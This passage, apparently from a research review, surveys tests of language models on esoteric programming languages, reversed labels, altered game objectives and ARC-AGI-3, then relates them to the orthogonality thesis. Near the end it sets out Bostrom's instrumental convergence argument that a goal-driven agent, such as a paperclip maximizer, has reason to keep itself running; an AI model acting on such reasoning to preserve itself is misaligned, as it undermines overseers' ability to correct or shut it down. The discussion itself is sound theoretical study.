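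| Shakespeare | The program reads like a play, and its nouns and adjectives stand for numbers | 11 | 2.5 |

The repository counts, from May 2026, cover projects that programmers had tagged with the language's name on GitHub, a code-sharing site. By this measure, Python is about 340 times as common as Brainfuck and over 60,000 times as common as Shakespeare. Tagging is optional, so the true totals are higher.

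### A small Brainfuck program

Sharma and Chopra give this example of a model's first attempt to add two integers in Brainfuck:

```
,>,[<+>-]<.
```

The first comma reads one character of input and stores its numerical code in the first cell. The `>` moves to the second cell, and the next comma reads another character into it. The commands in square brackets repeat until the second cell reaches zero. Each time round, the program moves left, adds one, moves right and subtracts one, so the loop adds the second cell's value to the first. The `<` then returns to the first cell, and the full stop prints the character whose code is stored there.

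This program correctly adds two cells, but it doesn't solve the problem. If the input is "5 7", it reads the character "5", whose code is 53, and then the space, whose code is 32. It adds these to get 85 and prints "U" instead of 12. The whole task takes one line in Python, but here a correct program has to turn characters into numbers, handle minus signs and numbers of several digits, and print the answer one digit at a time. A cell also can't hold a number above 255, so larger numbers need several cells.

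### Scores without tools

Sharma and Chopra gave each model documentation for the language, including the full set of commands and some example programs. In one version of the test, the model could revise its program up to five times. After each attempt, it saw the six test inputs, with its program's output and the expected output for each.

Even with this feedback, no model solved a problem above the easy level in any of the five languages. The top score was GPT-5.4's 11.2% in Befunge-98, where it solved nine of the 80 problems. In both Python and JavaScript, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80, while Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B missed one. GPT-5.4's default-counterfactual gap is therefore at least 89 points, much larger than most of the gaps from a single changed rule.

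Three worked examples raised scores by an average of 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. A single example had helped GPT-4 much more in base 8, but GPT-4 already knew most of the method there, and the models seem not to have known one for most of these languages. Befunge-98 may be a partial exception, because GPT-5.4 solved two easy problems in it without examples and seven with them. However, the examples share titles with test problems, such as "Sum Two Integers", so some of the gain may come from copying.

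In Brainfuck, the models mostly wrote valid programs that did the wrong thing. In Whitespace, every attempt failed before it could run, because the models kept including visible characters even when the prompt told them not to. Sharma and Chopra checked that the models' tokens can represent the necessary spaces and tabs, so tokenization did not make the task impossible.

It is unclear which models some of these scores describe. The March version of the paper reports that GPT-5.2 solved nine easy problems in Befunge-98 and five in Brainfuck. The May version reports the same counts for GPT-5.4, although the researchers had also changed the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. Both models evidently did badly, but these figures can't be used to compare them closely.

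### Rare languages or hard languages?

The difficulty confound is especially serious here because these languages are hard to write by design. Urban Müller created Brainfuck to have the smallest possible compiler, so it has no named variables, functions or multiplication command. A model could therefore fail in Brainfuck even if it had been trained on as much Brainfuck as Python.

Sharma and Chopra reply to this objection in Appendix Q, arguing that difficulty alone doesn't explain such low scores because AI systems have succeeded at harder things. Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and its AlphaEvolve found a faster way to multiply certain matrices. Models also do well in less common but conventional languages such as Rust. Sharma and Chopra also cite a test of recognising convex functions, in which accuracy declined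 gradually as the functions became more deeply nested, whereas in their own test it dropped suddenly to zero above the easy level.

These comparisons show that the models can handle difficult ideas, but the ideas in the 80 problems are simple, and Brainfuck is difficult because it requires keeping exact track of many small steps. The olympiad and matrix systems could also test large numbers of candidate solutions automatically. Rust is rarer than Python, but it has variables and functions, so its results can't separate the effect of rarity from the effect of Brainfuck's design. The convex-function test may even support the objection. Its scores fell from about 1.0 to about 0.2 as nesting increased, which shows that more steps alone can cause a large drop.

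The scores also don't closely follow how rare a language is. Models did better in Befunge-98 than in Brainfuck, although Befunge-98 has far fewer repositories. No model solved anything in Whitespace, which has more repositories than Befunge-98.

One of the researchers solved most of the problems in all five languages using the same documentation as the models, so the documentation contains enough information. This doesn't show that the task is easy, because the researcher could run programs while working, whereas the models couldn't, and the study has no scores from other people. Sharma and Chopra accept that they can't prove rarity is the cause. They suggest a much better test, which is to invent a small language and vary how much of it a model sees in training.

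### The same problems for coding agents

Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the 80 problems to six agents. They left out Unlambda because its programs ran too slowly. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
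| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |

Sharma and colleagues ran every agent three times in each language, and the number of problems it solved never varied by more than two across the three runs.

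The same agents score similarly, from 73.0% to 79.6%, on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs in Python projects. In the 2023 experiments, a model's score on a default task was usually somewhat predictive of its score on the variant, but here a high score on ordinary programming was a poor predictor of how well an agent would handle an unfamiliar language.

GPT-5.4 solved at most 11.2% of the problems in any language in one study, but nearly all of them in four languages in the other. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the gap.

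| | Without tools | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Running programs | Only by the researchers, after each answer | By the agent, as often as it liked |
| Attempts | One answer, with up to five revisions in some versions | Three official submissions per problem |
| Feedback from the official tests | Inputs, correct outputs and actual outputs, where revisions were allowed | Only which or how many tests passed |
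| Work on earlier problems | Not available | Saved in files that the agent could reuse |
| Other programming languages | Not available | Available |

The agents got less detailed feedback from the official tests, so seeing more of the answers does not explain why they did better. They had to devise their own test inputs and work out the correct outputs.

The ability to run programs cannot explain the whole improvement either. According to the *EsoLang-Bench* project page, two earlier agents, built on GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, could already run their programs in March. They scored about twice as high as models without tools, but their best score was only 13.8%, in Brainfuck. The newer models, the saved files and the longer sessions may all have contributed to the later results.

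The instructions may have changed too. A sample Shakespeare solution in the first paper includes the line "You are 72." The language guide for the agents warns that this exact line is invalid, because numbers must be built from nouns and adjectives. Unclear rules may therefore explain some of the low scores in Shakespeare.

### Python programs that write Brainfuck

The strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck rather than writing it directly. Sharma and colleagues call this strategy *metaprogramming*. The instructions did not suggest it.

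Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand. On the fourth problem, adding two integers, its handwritten 1,884-character program failed. The model then wrote a small Python library and used it to generate a 24,500-character Brainfuck program, which passed all six tests. It kept using the library for later problems.

The library does the bookkeeping that makes Brainfuck difficult. It names each cell and tracks which one the program is using. If the program is at cell 2 and needs cell 6, for example, a Python function works out the distance and writes `>>>>`. Other functions write the commands for copying a cell or checking whether two values are equal. The library stores a large number as a sign and a series of decimal digits, each in its own cell, so numbers can exceed 255. Once these functions work, the agent can combine them much as it would ordinary Python commands.

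Sharma and colleagues tested how much the strategy mattered by telling the two best agents to write Brainfuck directly. GPT-5.4 then solved 29 problems instead of 79, and Opus solved 27 instead of 64. When the agents could generate Brainfuck from another language instead of Python, GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems with JavaScript and 79 with Rust, and Opus solved 63 with JavaScript and 55 with Rust. So the agents did much better when they could work in a familiar language, but it didn't have to be Python.

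The drop may overstate the importance of generating code. To enforce the ban, the researchers also removed the command line, which the agents normally used to run and test programs. The agents might have solved some of the lost problems by hand if they had kept their usual tools.

The scores under the ban are still much higher than in the first study, where GPT-5.4 solved at most five Brainfuck problems, all easy. There are only 20 easy problems, so an agent that solved 29 must have solved at least nine harder ones. Even without translation, GPT-5.4 could therefore write more Brainfuck than its earlier score indicated.

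### What happened in Whitespace

Every model scored 0% in Whitespace, but three of the agents scored 100%. As an agent, Haiku solved 81.3% of the problems in Whitespace but only 5.0% in Brainfuck, although Brainfuck is much more common online.

A likely reason is that Whitespace is a fairly ordinary language written in invisible characters. It has commands for multiplying, dividing and reading a whole number, all of which a Brainfuck programmer has to build from scratch. Before starting the first problem, Opus wrote an 84-line Python program that converted readable names such as "push" and "add" into spaces and tabs.

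Sharma and colleagues state in an online summary that agents solve Whitespace without such a program and that the ban on generating code barely affected their scores. This is hard to reconcile with the record of what Opus did. Either way, the models could follow the rules of Whitespace, and they scored zero earlier largely because it is hard to type correctly in a single reply.

The agents' results also weaken the case that rarity explains the original gap. Brainfuck is the most common of these four languages online, yet it was the hardest or joint hardest for every agent except Kimi, which did slightly worse in Shakespeare. The amount of bookkeeping a language requires seems to matter more. Familiarity still seems to matter, because the agents handled the bookkeeping by moving it into a language they knew well.

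### Giving weaker agents advice or code

The weaker agents might have failed because they didn't think of generating code, or because they couldn't do it well. Sharma and colleagues tested this by giving them two kinds of help. One was a page of advice, based on Opus's successful work, to treat Python as a compiler, store numbers as decimal digits and test cases such as zero and negative numbers. The other added a small library of code from the strongest agents, without any solutions to the problems. The table shows how many of the 80 problems each agent solved.

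| Agent | Language | No help | Advice | Advice and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice made little difference, but the code helped Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini a lot, and Sonnet matched Opus's own score in Brainfuck. Sharma and colleagues conclude that these two agents could use the strategy but had trouble building the tools for it. Haiku couldn't use the tools even when it had them.

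This explanation is convincing for Brainfuck, where the library already included the hardest parts, such as multi-digit arithmetic. Opus and GPT-5.4, which wrote the library, had worked through the same 80 problems, so its functions probably suited the test unusually well. The explanation is less clear for Befunge-98, where the code was only a simulator for checking programs and the agents already had a way to run them. It is hard to see why a second way to run programs would raise GPT-5.4 mini from 11 solved problems to 64, unless the model learned how the language works by reading the simulator's code.

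### The cost in steps and tokens

Translation makes the final programs very long. Opus needed 24,500 characters of Brainfuck to add two integers, and another of its early programs had 32,522. Most of this length adds little work for the model, because Python code generates the characters. The model's work is in designing the library, testing it and fixing its mistakes.

That work can take many steps. In one Brainfuck session, Opus was allowed to skip problems and return to them later. Around entry 1,400 in the transcript, it still had 23 problems to retry. But solving problems takes less work once the library exists. In another session, Opus could run up to 30 tests per problem, but it usually needed no more than three for the problems it solved, although one took 19.

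Sharma and colleagues also counted the tokens that the three Claude agents produced on the first 20 problems. Opus solved all 20 in Befunge-98 with about half as many tokens as Sonnet, and it also used fewer tokens than Sonnet in Brainfuck. A better strategy therefore saved effort overall, even though it took more work at the start. These counts compare agents with one another, so they don't show how many more tokens it takes to solve a problem in Brainfuck than in Python.

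More test runs did not make up for a poor strategy. When the researchers raised the limit from three runs per problem to 30 and then removed it, Opus improved in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98, Sonnet improved only in Befunge-98, and Haiku hardly improved.

### General competence or a way around its absence

An agent that writes Python to generate Brainfuck turns an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. This raises the same dispute over what counts as general competence as when GPT-4 used code to solve puzzles with a shuffled alphabet, but the coding agents provide more evidence.

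The case for competence is that translation requires an accurate understanding of the new rules. A Python function that copies a Brainfuck cell works only if its author knows exactly what each command does. The agents also had to notice that their first approach was failing and design another. Human programmers similarly rely on compilers to produce the basic instructions that a processor carries out, and it would be odd to conclude from this that they can't program a computer.

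Translation is also more general than Gemma 2 9B's method of correcting the ordinary answer, which works only for some changed rules. A generator has no such limit in principle, because Brainfuck can express any calculation that Python can.

However, both agents solved less than half as many problems under the ban. Their problem-solving skill did not transfer fully to Brainfuck itself, and they depended on being able to use a familiar language. The strategy also suited the setting unusually well, because the rules were short and complete and the agents could test a program as often as they liked. Many unfamiliar tasks have no such rules, and some offer no quick way to tell that an answer is wrong.

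The agents may also have known more about these languages than the test designers assumed. Brainfuck dates from 1993, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they can't inspect the training data of the strongest models. An agent that generated Brainfuck from another language could have remembered the idea rather than invented it.

The best agents probably had a general ability to get unfamiliar programs working when they could use tools. Tools alone don't explain their success, since most of the weaker agents had the same tools and failed in Brainfuck. The base-9 test measured a different ability, which was carrying out a changed procedure reliably without help. The agents' scores are therefore only weak evidence of how abstractly a model represents addition or a loop.

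### Later models and private languages

Sharma and Chopra planned to repeat their test on 1 November 2026 with at least 40 unpublished problems. No results from that round are known, nor are any published scores for GPT-6 or other later models. The current problems leave the best agents little room to improve their scores, since GPT-5.4 missed only one of the 320.

A private language would reduce the chance that a model has seen the answers. CaseysEvals' *EsoBench* (2025) uses an invented language and gives the model no manual, only a list of the language's symbols and one example program with its output. The model then has up to 50 attempts to learn the rules by running its own programs. The benchmark's easiest task requires only copying a pattern, while the hardest depends on features that the example doesn't show. As in the MatheMagic tasks that don't state the rule, the model has to discover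 the rules as well as follow them.

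## Experiments that change the objective instead of the rules

Far more experiments change the rules than change the objective. An agent that has to write Brainfuck, for example, must still print the right sum. When the objective does change, a model can do badly because it misunderstands the new objective, can't work out which moves serve it, or falls back on the usual one. Few researchers designed their studies to separate these causes.

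### Reversed labels

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 labelled examples of each kind and then a new case to label. In one task, they labelled favourable example reviews "negative" and unfavourable ones "positive".

The examples reverse the usual labels, so "positive" is correct exactly when the review is unfavourable. With only two labels, every answer that follows the examples would normally be a mistake. A milder description is that the model judges the review as usual and swaps the label at the end.

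The researchers scored answers against the ordinary labels, so a model that followed the reversed examples perfectly would score close to zero. Over six tasks, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with ordinary examples to 22.5% with fully reversed ones. It therefore matched the reversed labels 77.5% of the time, a default-counterfactual gap of about 13 points. Google's PaLM models, which differ only in size, went as low as 31%. Smaller models hardly changed their answers, and GPT-3 fell only to about chance.

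Small models and instruction-trained models seem to have failed for different reasons. Small models still lost much of their accuracy when Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which have no usual meaning in the task. They probably learned too little from the examples in either test to pick up the new criterion. Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM with further training on instructions, was better than PaLM at learning "foo" and "bar". But when the labels were fully reversed, it never followed them more often than chance. It could learn a new criterion, but it tended to return to the usual one when the labels were familiar words.

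### Larger models that do worse

In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) seem to have found the opposite. They ran a contest to find cases of inverse scaling, where larger models do worse than smaller ones, and gave prizes to 11 of the 99 entries.

The winning task closest to a changed objective adds "not" to ordinary quiz questions. One example is what a beagle is not a type of, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the choices. Small models scored about the same as random guessing, and many larger ones scored worse because they chose answers like "dog". People hired to check the questions agreed with the intended answers 98% of the time, so unclear wording wasn't the problem.

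In another task, π is redefined as 462, and the model must give its first digit. In every series of models, the largest did worse than the smallest. In a third task, the model must give a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". GPT-4 did worse on this task than any GPT-3 model.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a model learns to answer the ordinary question before it learns to handle the "not", and that in between it confidently answers the ordinary question instead. These mistakes are reversion errors, but they don't show whether the model failed to detect the "not" or detected it and couldn't use it.

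The two studies may disagree because their prompts gave different amounts of evidence about the new criterion. Wei and colleagues gave 32 examples of it, whereas these contest tasks mostly relied on a single instruction or word. A larger model is more strongly biased toward patterns from training, but it also learns better from examples, and enough examples could outweigh the bias. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) supports this explanation. It reports that performance recovered in the largest models on six of the eleven contest tasks, and that with one worked example in the prompt, performance recovered or stayed flat on all eleven.

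A low score on reversed labels is a failure only if the model had some sign that the labels were reversed. McKenzie and colleagues note that swapping "true" and "false" in an answer key would almost certainly produce inverse scaling, since a better model would have more of its answers marked wrong.

Later results are mixed, and they mostly come from small or older models:

- *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with reversed labels, even with as many examples as the experiment allowed.
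- *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) swaps "yes" and "no" in a task about whether a series of steps leads back to the start. Examples in the prompt were not enough, but fine-tuning helped considerably.
- *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) is more positive. All its models, including some with little more than a billion weights, improved with reversed examples when the answer depended on a given passage. But a model that starts by giving the ordinary answers can improve a lot and still be far from following the reversed criterion.

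We know of no published test of reversed labels on the leading models of late 2026. The nearest evidence comes from the penalty shootouts of Albright and colleagues, where DeepSeek-R1 made no mistakes when a team scored by missing the net. The prompt stated the new objective, so the model didn't have to infer it.

### When three in a row loses

In *Beyond Perception Errors*, Alam (2026) reversed the winning condition in tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Reversi and Dots and Boxes, so that a player with three in a row loses at tic-tac-toe, for example. Alam showed finished boards to fourteen models that can read images and asked them to name the winner or the loser. The boards were the same under the normal and reversed conditions, so they were equally hard to read.

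Alam also replaced "winner" and "loser" with the made-up words "KAP" and "POM". In another version, the prompt defined KAP as a favourable outcome and POM as an unfavourable one. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score about 50.

| Wording | Usual objective | Reversed objective | Usual, chain of thought | Reversed, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Winner" and "loser" | 67.1 | 52.5 | 85.0 | 74.1 |
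| Made-up words | 65.4 | 63.1 | 84.8 | 84.1 |
| Made-up words, explained as favourable and unfavourable | 66.2 | 53.5 | 85.5 | 77.3 |

This is the best evidence that models fall back on the usual objective. They could apply the reversed condition when the outcomes had meaningless names, just as the Qwen models could learn arithmetic operators when letters replaced the familiar symbols. The gap returned when the prompt described one outcome as favourable, even without the word "winner". Some models did much worse than guessing. Molmo2-4B, a small open model, was right only 22.2% of the time in Reversi when the player with fewer pieces won, so it must usually have chosen the player with more.

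GPT-5.2 had the highest average scores without a chain of thought, but its average fell from 88.0% to 76.4% when the winning condition was reversed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only model that did better under the reversed condition, rising from 66.8% to 71.7%. Training on one winning condition made models worse at the opposite one, while training on both improved performance on both.

The models only had to judge finished games. Playing to lose would also require them to choose moves that lead to a loss, and no known published study has had language models play whole games this way. Difficulty would seriously confound such a study, because a model could understand that it should lose and still not know how. *Misère Games and Misère Quotients*, a set of course notes, describes games in which whoever moves last loses as generally "vastly more difficult" than games in which the last mover wins.

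*TTT-Bench* (2025) tests models on four simple games in the style of tic-tac-toe, without reversing the objective. Its results give a hint of how well models evaluate positions in unfamiliar games. In one game, the open reasoning model QwQ-32B found 96% of the immediately winning moves but only 51% of the forks, which are moves that create two threats. It could apply the winning condition, so its weakness was in identifying positions that lead to a win. However, forks require more looking ahead in any game, so this doesn't show that the unfamiliar objective caused the difficulty.

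### Changed payoffs

*Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) changed how many points each outcome was worth. It started with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell lists the player's own points first, then the other player's.

| Original payoffs | Other cooperates | Other defects |
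|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4, 4 | 1, 6 |
| Defect | 6, 1 | 2, 2 |

| Altered payoffs | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 6, 6 | 1, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose the other player cooperates with probability q. Under the original payoffs, cooperating earns an average of 4q + (1 − q) = 1 + 3q points, and defecting earns 6q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 4q, so defecting is better in a single round whatever the other player does. Under the altered payoffs, cooperating earns 1 + 5q and defecting earns 2 + 2q, so cooperating is better when q is above 1/3.

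Each game lasted 16 rounds, which complicates the comparison. Cooperating can make sense in the original game too, if it encourages the other player to cooperate. Two players who always cooperate get 64 points each under the original payoffs, while two who always defect get 32.

The next table shows each model's average score over five games against a copy of itself, with the simplest prompt. Constant cooperation would earn 64 points under the original payoffs and 96 under the altered ones, while constant defection would earn 32 under both. All these models date from 2024 or 2025 and have stronger successors.

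| Model | Original payoffs | Altered payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.0 | 96.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.0 | 96.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 96.0 |
| Mistral Large | 61.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.4 | 84.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with thinking | 32.0 | 68.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36.8 | 43.8 |

Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7 and Llama cooperated in every round under both the original and the altered payoffs. The scores of 96 alone therefore don't show that these models noticed the change, although Georgousis and colleagues interpret the scores as a sign that the models adapted. Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking provides better evidence of adaptation, because it apparently defected throughout the original game but must have cooperated often under the altered payoffs. It did not adapt reliably, since its scores under the altered payoffs had a standard deviation of 32.6 points.

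DeepSeek R1 adapted least. One of its opponents was a program that alternated between defecting and cooperating. Under the altered payoffs, matching this program's moves would earn 64 points, always cooperating 56, and always defecting 48. With the three basic prompts, DeepSeek averaged between 47.8 and 49.0 points, so it probably kept defecting.

DeepSeek may have fallen back on the usual strategy for the Prisoner's Dilemma, or it may have defected to guarantee at least two points a round. The altered game is also harder to play perfectly against this opponent. Constant defection earned the maximum of 64 under the original payoffs, but under the altered ones a player has to predict each of the opponent's moves, and no model averaged more than 58.

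The researchers also renamed the moves "Stag" and "Hare", after the Stag Hunt, a well-known game that has the altered payoffs. The captions are swapped on the results for new names alone and for new names with new payoffs. In the results captioned as new names alone, copies of the same model earn 96 points each, which is impossible under the original payoffs.

With the captions exchanged, the new names alone lowered Mistral Large's score against a copy of itself from 61.4 to 52.6. When the payoffs also changed, the new names raised its score from 66.2 to 96.0, perhaps because the whole game was now familiar. In the same comparison, Claude Sonnet 4 without thinking fell from 84.4 to 71.8, so familiar names didn't help every model.

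In Rock-Paper-Scissors, Georgousis and colleagues tripled the points that Paper wins from Rock. If the opponent plays Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities r, p and s, the average payoffs are:

- Rock: s − 3p
- Paper: 3r − s
- Scissors: p − r

A player is safe from exploitation when all three are zero, which happens at r = p = 1/5 and s = 3/5. The best defensive strategy therefore changes from playing each move a third of the time to playing Scissors 60% of the time. Against someone who still plays all three moves equally often, the best move is Paper, which gains an average of (3 − 1)/3 = 2/3 of a point per round.

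Many models stayed close to the equal mix. They may have fallen back on the usual strategy, or understood the payoffs but been unable to work out the new mix. Scores from games between copies of a model can't distinguish these explanations, because one player's gain is the other's loss and the average is always zero. Georgousis and colleagues look for a shift towards the moves with higher rewards, but that is the wrong test for a player seeking the safe mix, which favours Scissors.

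The prompts stated all the payoffs, but the study had no comprehension check. It also limited answers to 50 tokens, which left the models little room to work out a strategy. The evidence on changed payoffs is therefore limited, and it can't show how today's leading models would play.

### Games that never state the goal

In ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, the player receives no instructions and has to discover the objective by acting. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that describes the test, lists setting goals among the abilities the test measures, along with exploring, modelling the environment and planning.

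The score depends on how many actions an agent needs compared with people playing for the first time. According to *Schema* (2026), which tests a method for such games, a completed level earns

min(1.15, (h/a)²),

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the agent's number. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level. Unfinished levels earn nothing, and later levels count for more.

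When the test came out in March 2026, Particle.news reported scores of 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.26% for GPT-5.4 and 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Smaller models still scored far lower, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81%.

The software around a model, called a harness, has a large effect on these scores. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 did much better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress its history. With these settings, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had completed any level beyond the first. Some of the early failures therefore happened because the model could not remember what it had already tried.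 EconoTimes (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one adapted to its provider. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 also used an adapted harness to get its perfect score.

The visual format may also have hidden some of the models' ability. *DiG-bench* (2026), a collection of text games with undisclosed rules, comes with five extra games that imitate the logic of ARC-AGI-3 games in short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five, although it had scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 itself. The imitations are not exact, because some of the original puzzles are spatial.

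Even so, discovering what to do can be the main obstacle. In one comparison from *DiG-bench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed seven of eight levels when it had the rules and two when it didn't. ARC Prize's analysis of GPT-6 Astra similarly found that once a leading model understood how a game worked, it generally needed about as many actions as a person. Failures on these games therefore seem to come more from not understanding what the game requires than from choosing poor moves afterwards. Neither result separates finding the goal from finding the rules, because the player has to discover both.

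The goals in these games are hidden, but people who have never seen the games can work them out, so the goals can't be very strange to them. GPT-6.2's perfect score shows that it can find and pursue goals that people can also find. The games don't test whether it can pursue a goal that conflicts with what a player would expect.

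## Whether the results bear on unusual goals

No known experiment has given a language model a truly strange goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and measured how well the model pursued it. The results on changed rules may still be relevant, because if a model is worse at tasks that rarely appear in its training text, it might also be worse at pursuing things people rarely want. That would count against some versions of the orthogonality thesis but not others.

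### The weak claim and the strong claim

Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the axes of a graph on which every point is a logically possible agent. A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake. Possible final goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating digits of pi forever. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. For example, a very unintelligent system may not have enough memory for a very complex goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

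Because of exceptions like these, Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, calls the thesis false if taken literally. For example, an agent couldn't function if it needed twenty years to check what its goal was. Armstrong defends a narrower version, in which highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goal that is not too complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. Anyone who denies this has to accept that, for some goal, no pattern of reinforcement learning could train an efficient agent to pursue it, and a human society with huge resources and a million years would fail to design one.

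Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online article mainly by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, separates two claims. The weak claim is that for any achievable goal, some possible agent pursues it effectively. The strong claim is that this agent need not be any more complex or less efficient because of its goal, except to the extent that the goal itself is hard to achieve. Neither claim covers goals that can't be achieved, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

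Yudkowsky supports the strong claim with a thought experiment. If aliens offered people a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make many. According to the strong claim, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at making them as an equally intelligent agent that does it for the money.

Researchers disagree about how much inefficiency would refute the strong claim. In the discussion below the Arbital article, Yudkowsky suggests that the thesis holds if a paperclip maximizer could be 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, had assumed a stricter standard, in which the difference in efficiency shrinks towards zero as agents become more sophisticated.

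### Which claims the experiments could trouble

Failures by language models, such as GPT-4's trouble with base 9, can't refute the weak claim, because it requires only that a suitable agent exist among all possible designs. Yudkowsky also accepts that particular designs may suit only some goals. For example, the theoretical agent AIXI-tl can care only about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal.

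The strong claim is more vulnerable to these results, but it too is about what a good design could achieve, and developers did not design language models to pursue strange goals efficiently. The models' failures would count against it only if every efficient learner had to share the same weakness, perhaps because any system with limited computing power has to specialise in what it meets most often. Fu and colleagues found that transformers trained only on base-15 sums developed internal representations suited to base 15, which suggests that the weakness is not built into the models' design. However, transformers trained in base 16 did not develop the expected representations.

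The experiments bear most directly on a third claim, that a system trained on human text will pursue unusual goals about as well as usual ones. This doesn't follow from the weak claim or the strong one. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for moving from the claim that intelligence and motivation could vary independently to the claim that we should expect almost no relationship between them.

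A gap in competence also doesn't show which goals a system is likely to acquire, because a model could acquire a strange goal even if it is bad at pursuing it.

### The argument from rare tasks

The case for a connection between changed rules and unusual goals goes like this:

1. The rarer a task is in a system's training, the less competent the system is at it.
2. Pursuing an unusual goal means doing rare tasks.
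3. So the system is less competent at pursuing unusual goals.

Good evidence shows that older models working without tools do worse on rarer tasks, as GPT-4 did with rare cipher shifts. In newer models, rarity often affects accuracy much less, especially when they can reason at length or run code. But GPT-5.4 and eight other models still did much worse on altered riddles when they answered without extended reasoning.

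A task that is rare in text can still be common in training, because developers can generate as much practice on it as they like if they can check the answers. A model could therefore be highly competent at tasks that rarely appear on web pages.

Even if competence does fall with rarity, an unusual goal could handicap an agent slightly or severely, depending on how much of the work is rare. Suppose a project requires 20 steps, and an agent succeeds at each familiar step 99% of the time and each rare step 90% of the time, independently of the other steps. If all the steps are familiar, the agent completes the project about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). With two rare steps, this falls to 68%, and with 20 rare steps, to 12%.

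### A strange end with familiar means

The main reply is that pursuing an unusual goal mostly involves common tasks. An agent trying to make as many paperclips as possible has to buy steel wire, compare suppliers, maintain the machines that bend the wire, pay for electricity, and plan where to build the next factory. Manuals, textbooks and business records describe all of this work, and the agent's strange goal doesn't change how a machine breaks down.

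Bostrom's second thesis, *instrumental convergence*, supports this reply. He argues that some instrumental goals are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For example, an agent that doesn't value survival for its own sake may still have a reason to survive, because it can then keep working towards its goal. Yudkowsky similarly argues in the Arbital article that a paperclip maximizer doesn't need curiosity to study electromagnetism if it can see that the knowledge will later help it make paperclips.

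Human text also describes people working hard at things they don't value for their own sake. Armstrong observes that people's instrumental goals, such as filling in papers, walking dogs and putting sharks into tanks, seem far more varied than their final goals. A person with a gun to their head may work carefully towards whatever the gunman wants without becoming less intelligent. A model that learns from such text could learn to separate skill from motive, because the text shows people using the same skills for many different goals.

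This reply is strong for paperclips but weaker for some goals that require rare tasks. A player who wants to lose at chess, for example, has to look for moves that most chess books treat as mistakes. But how strange a goal sounds is a poor guide to how rare its tasks are. Nobody's only goal is to calculate digits of pi forever, yet doing so needs only ordinary mathematics and engineering.

### Judging every choice by a strange standard

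The reply depends on an agent being able to use familiar skills without the familiar objectives that usually guide them. But an agent also has to choose between options, and judging them by a strange standard is itself an unfamiliar task. Even if every practical step in the paperclip project is ordinary, the agent may make such a judgement at each one.

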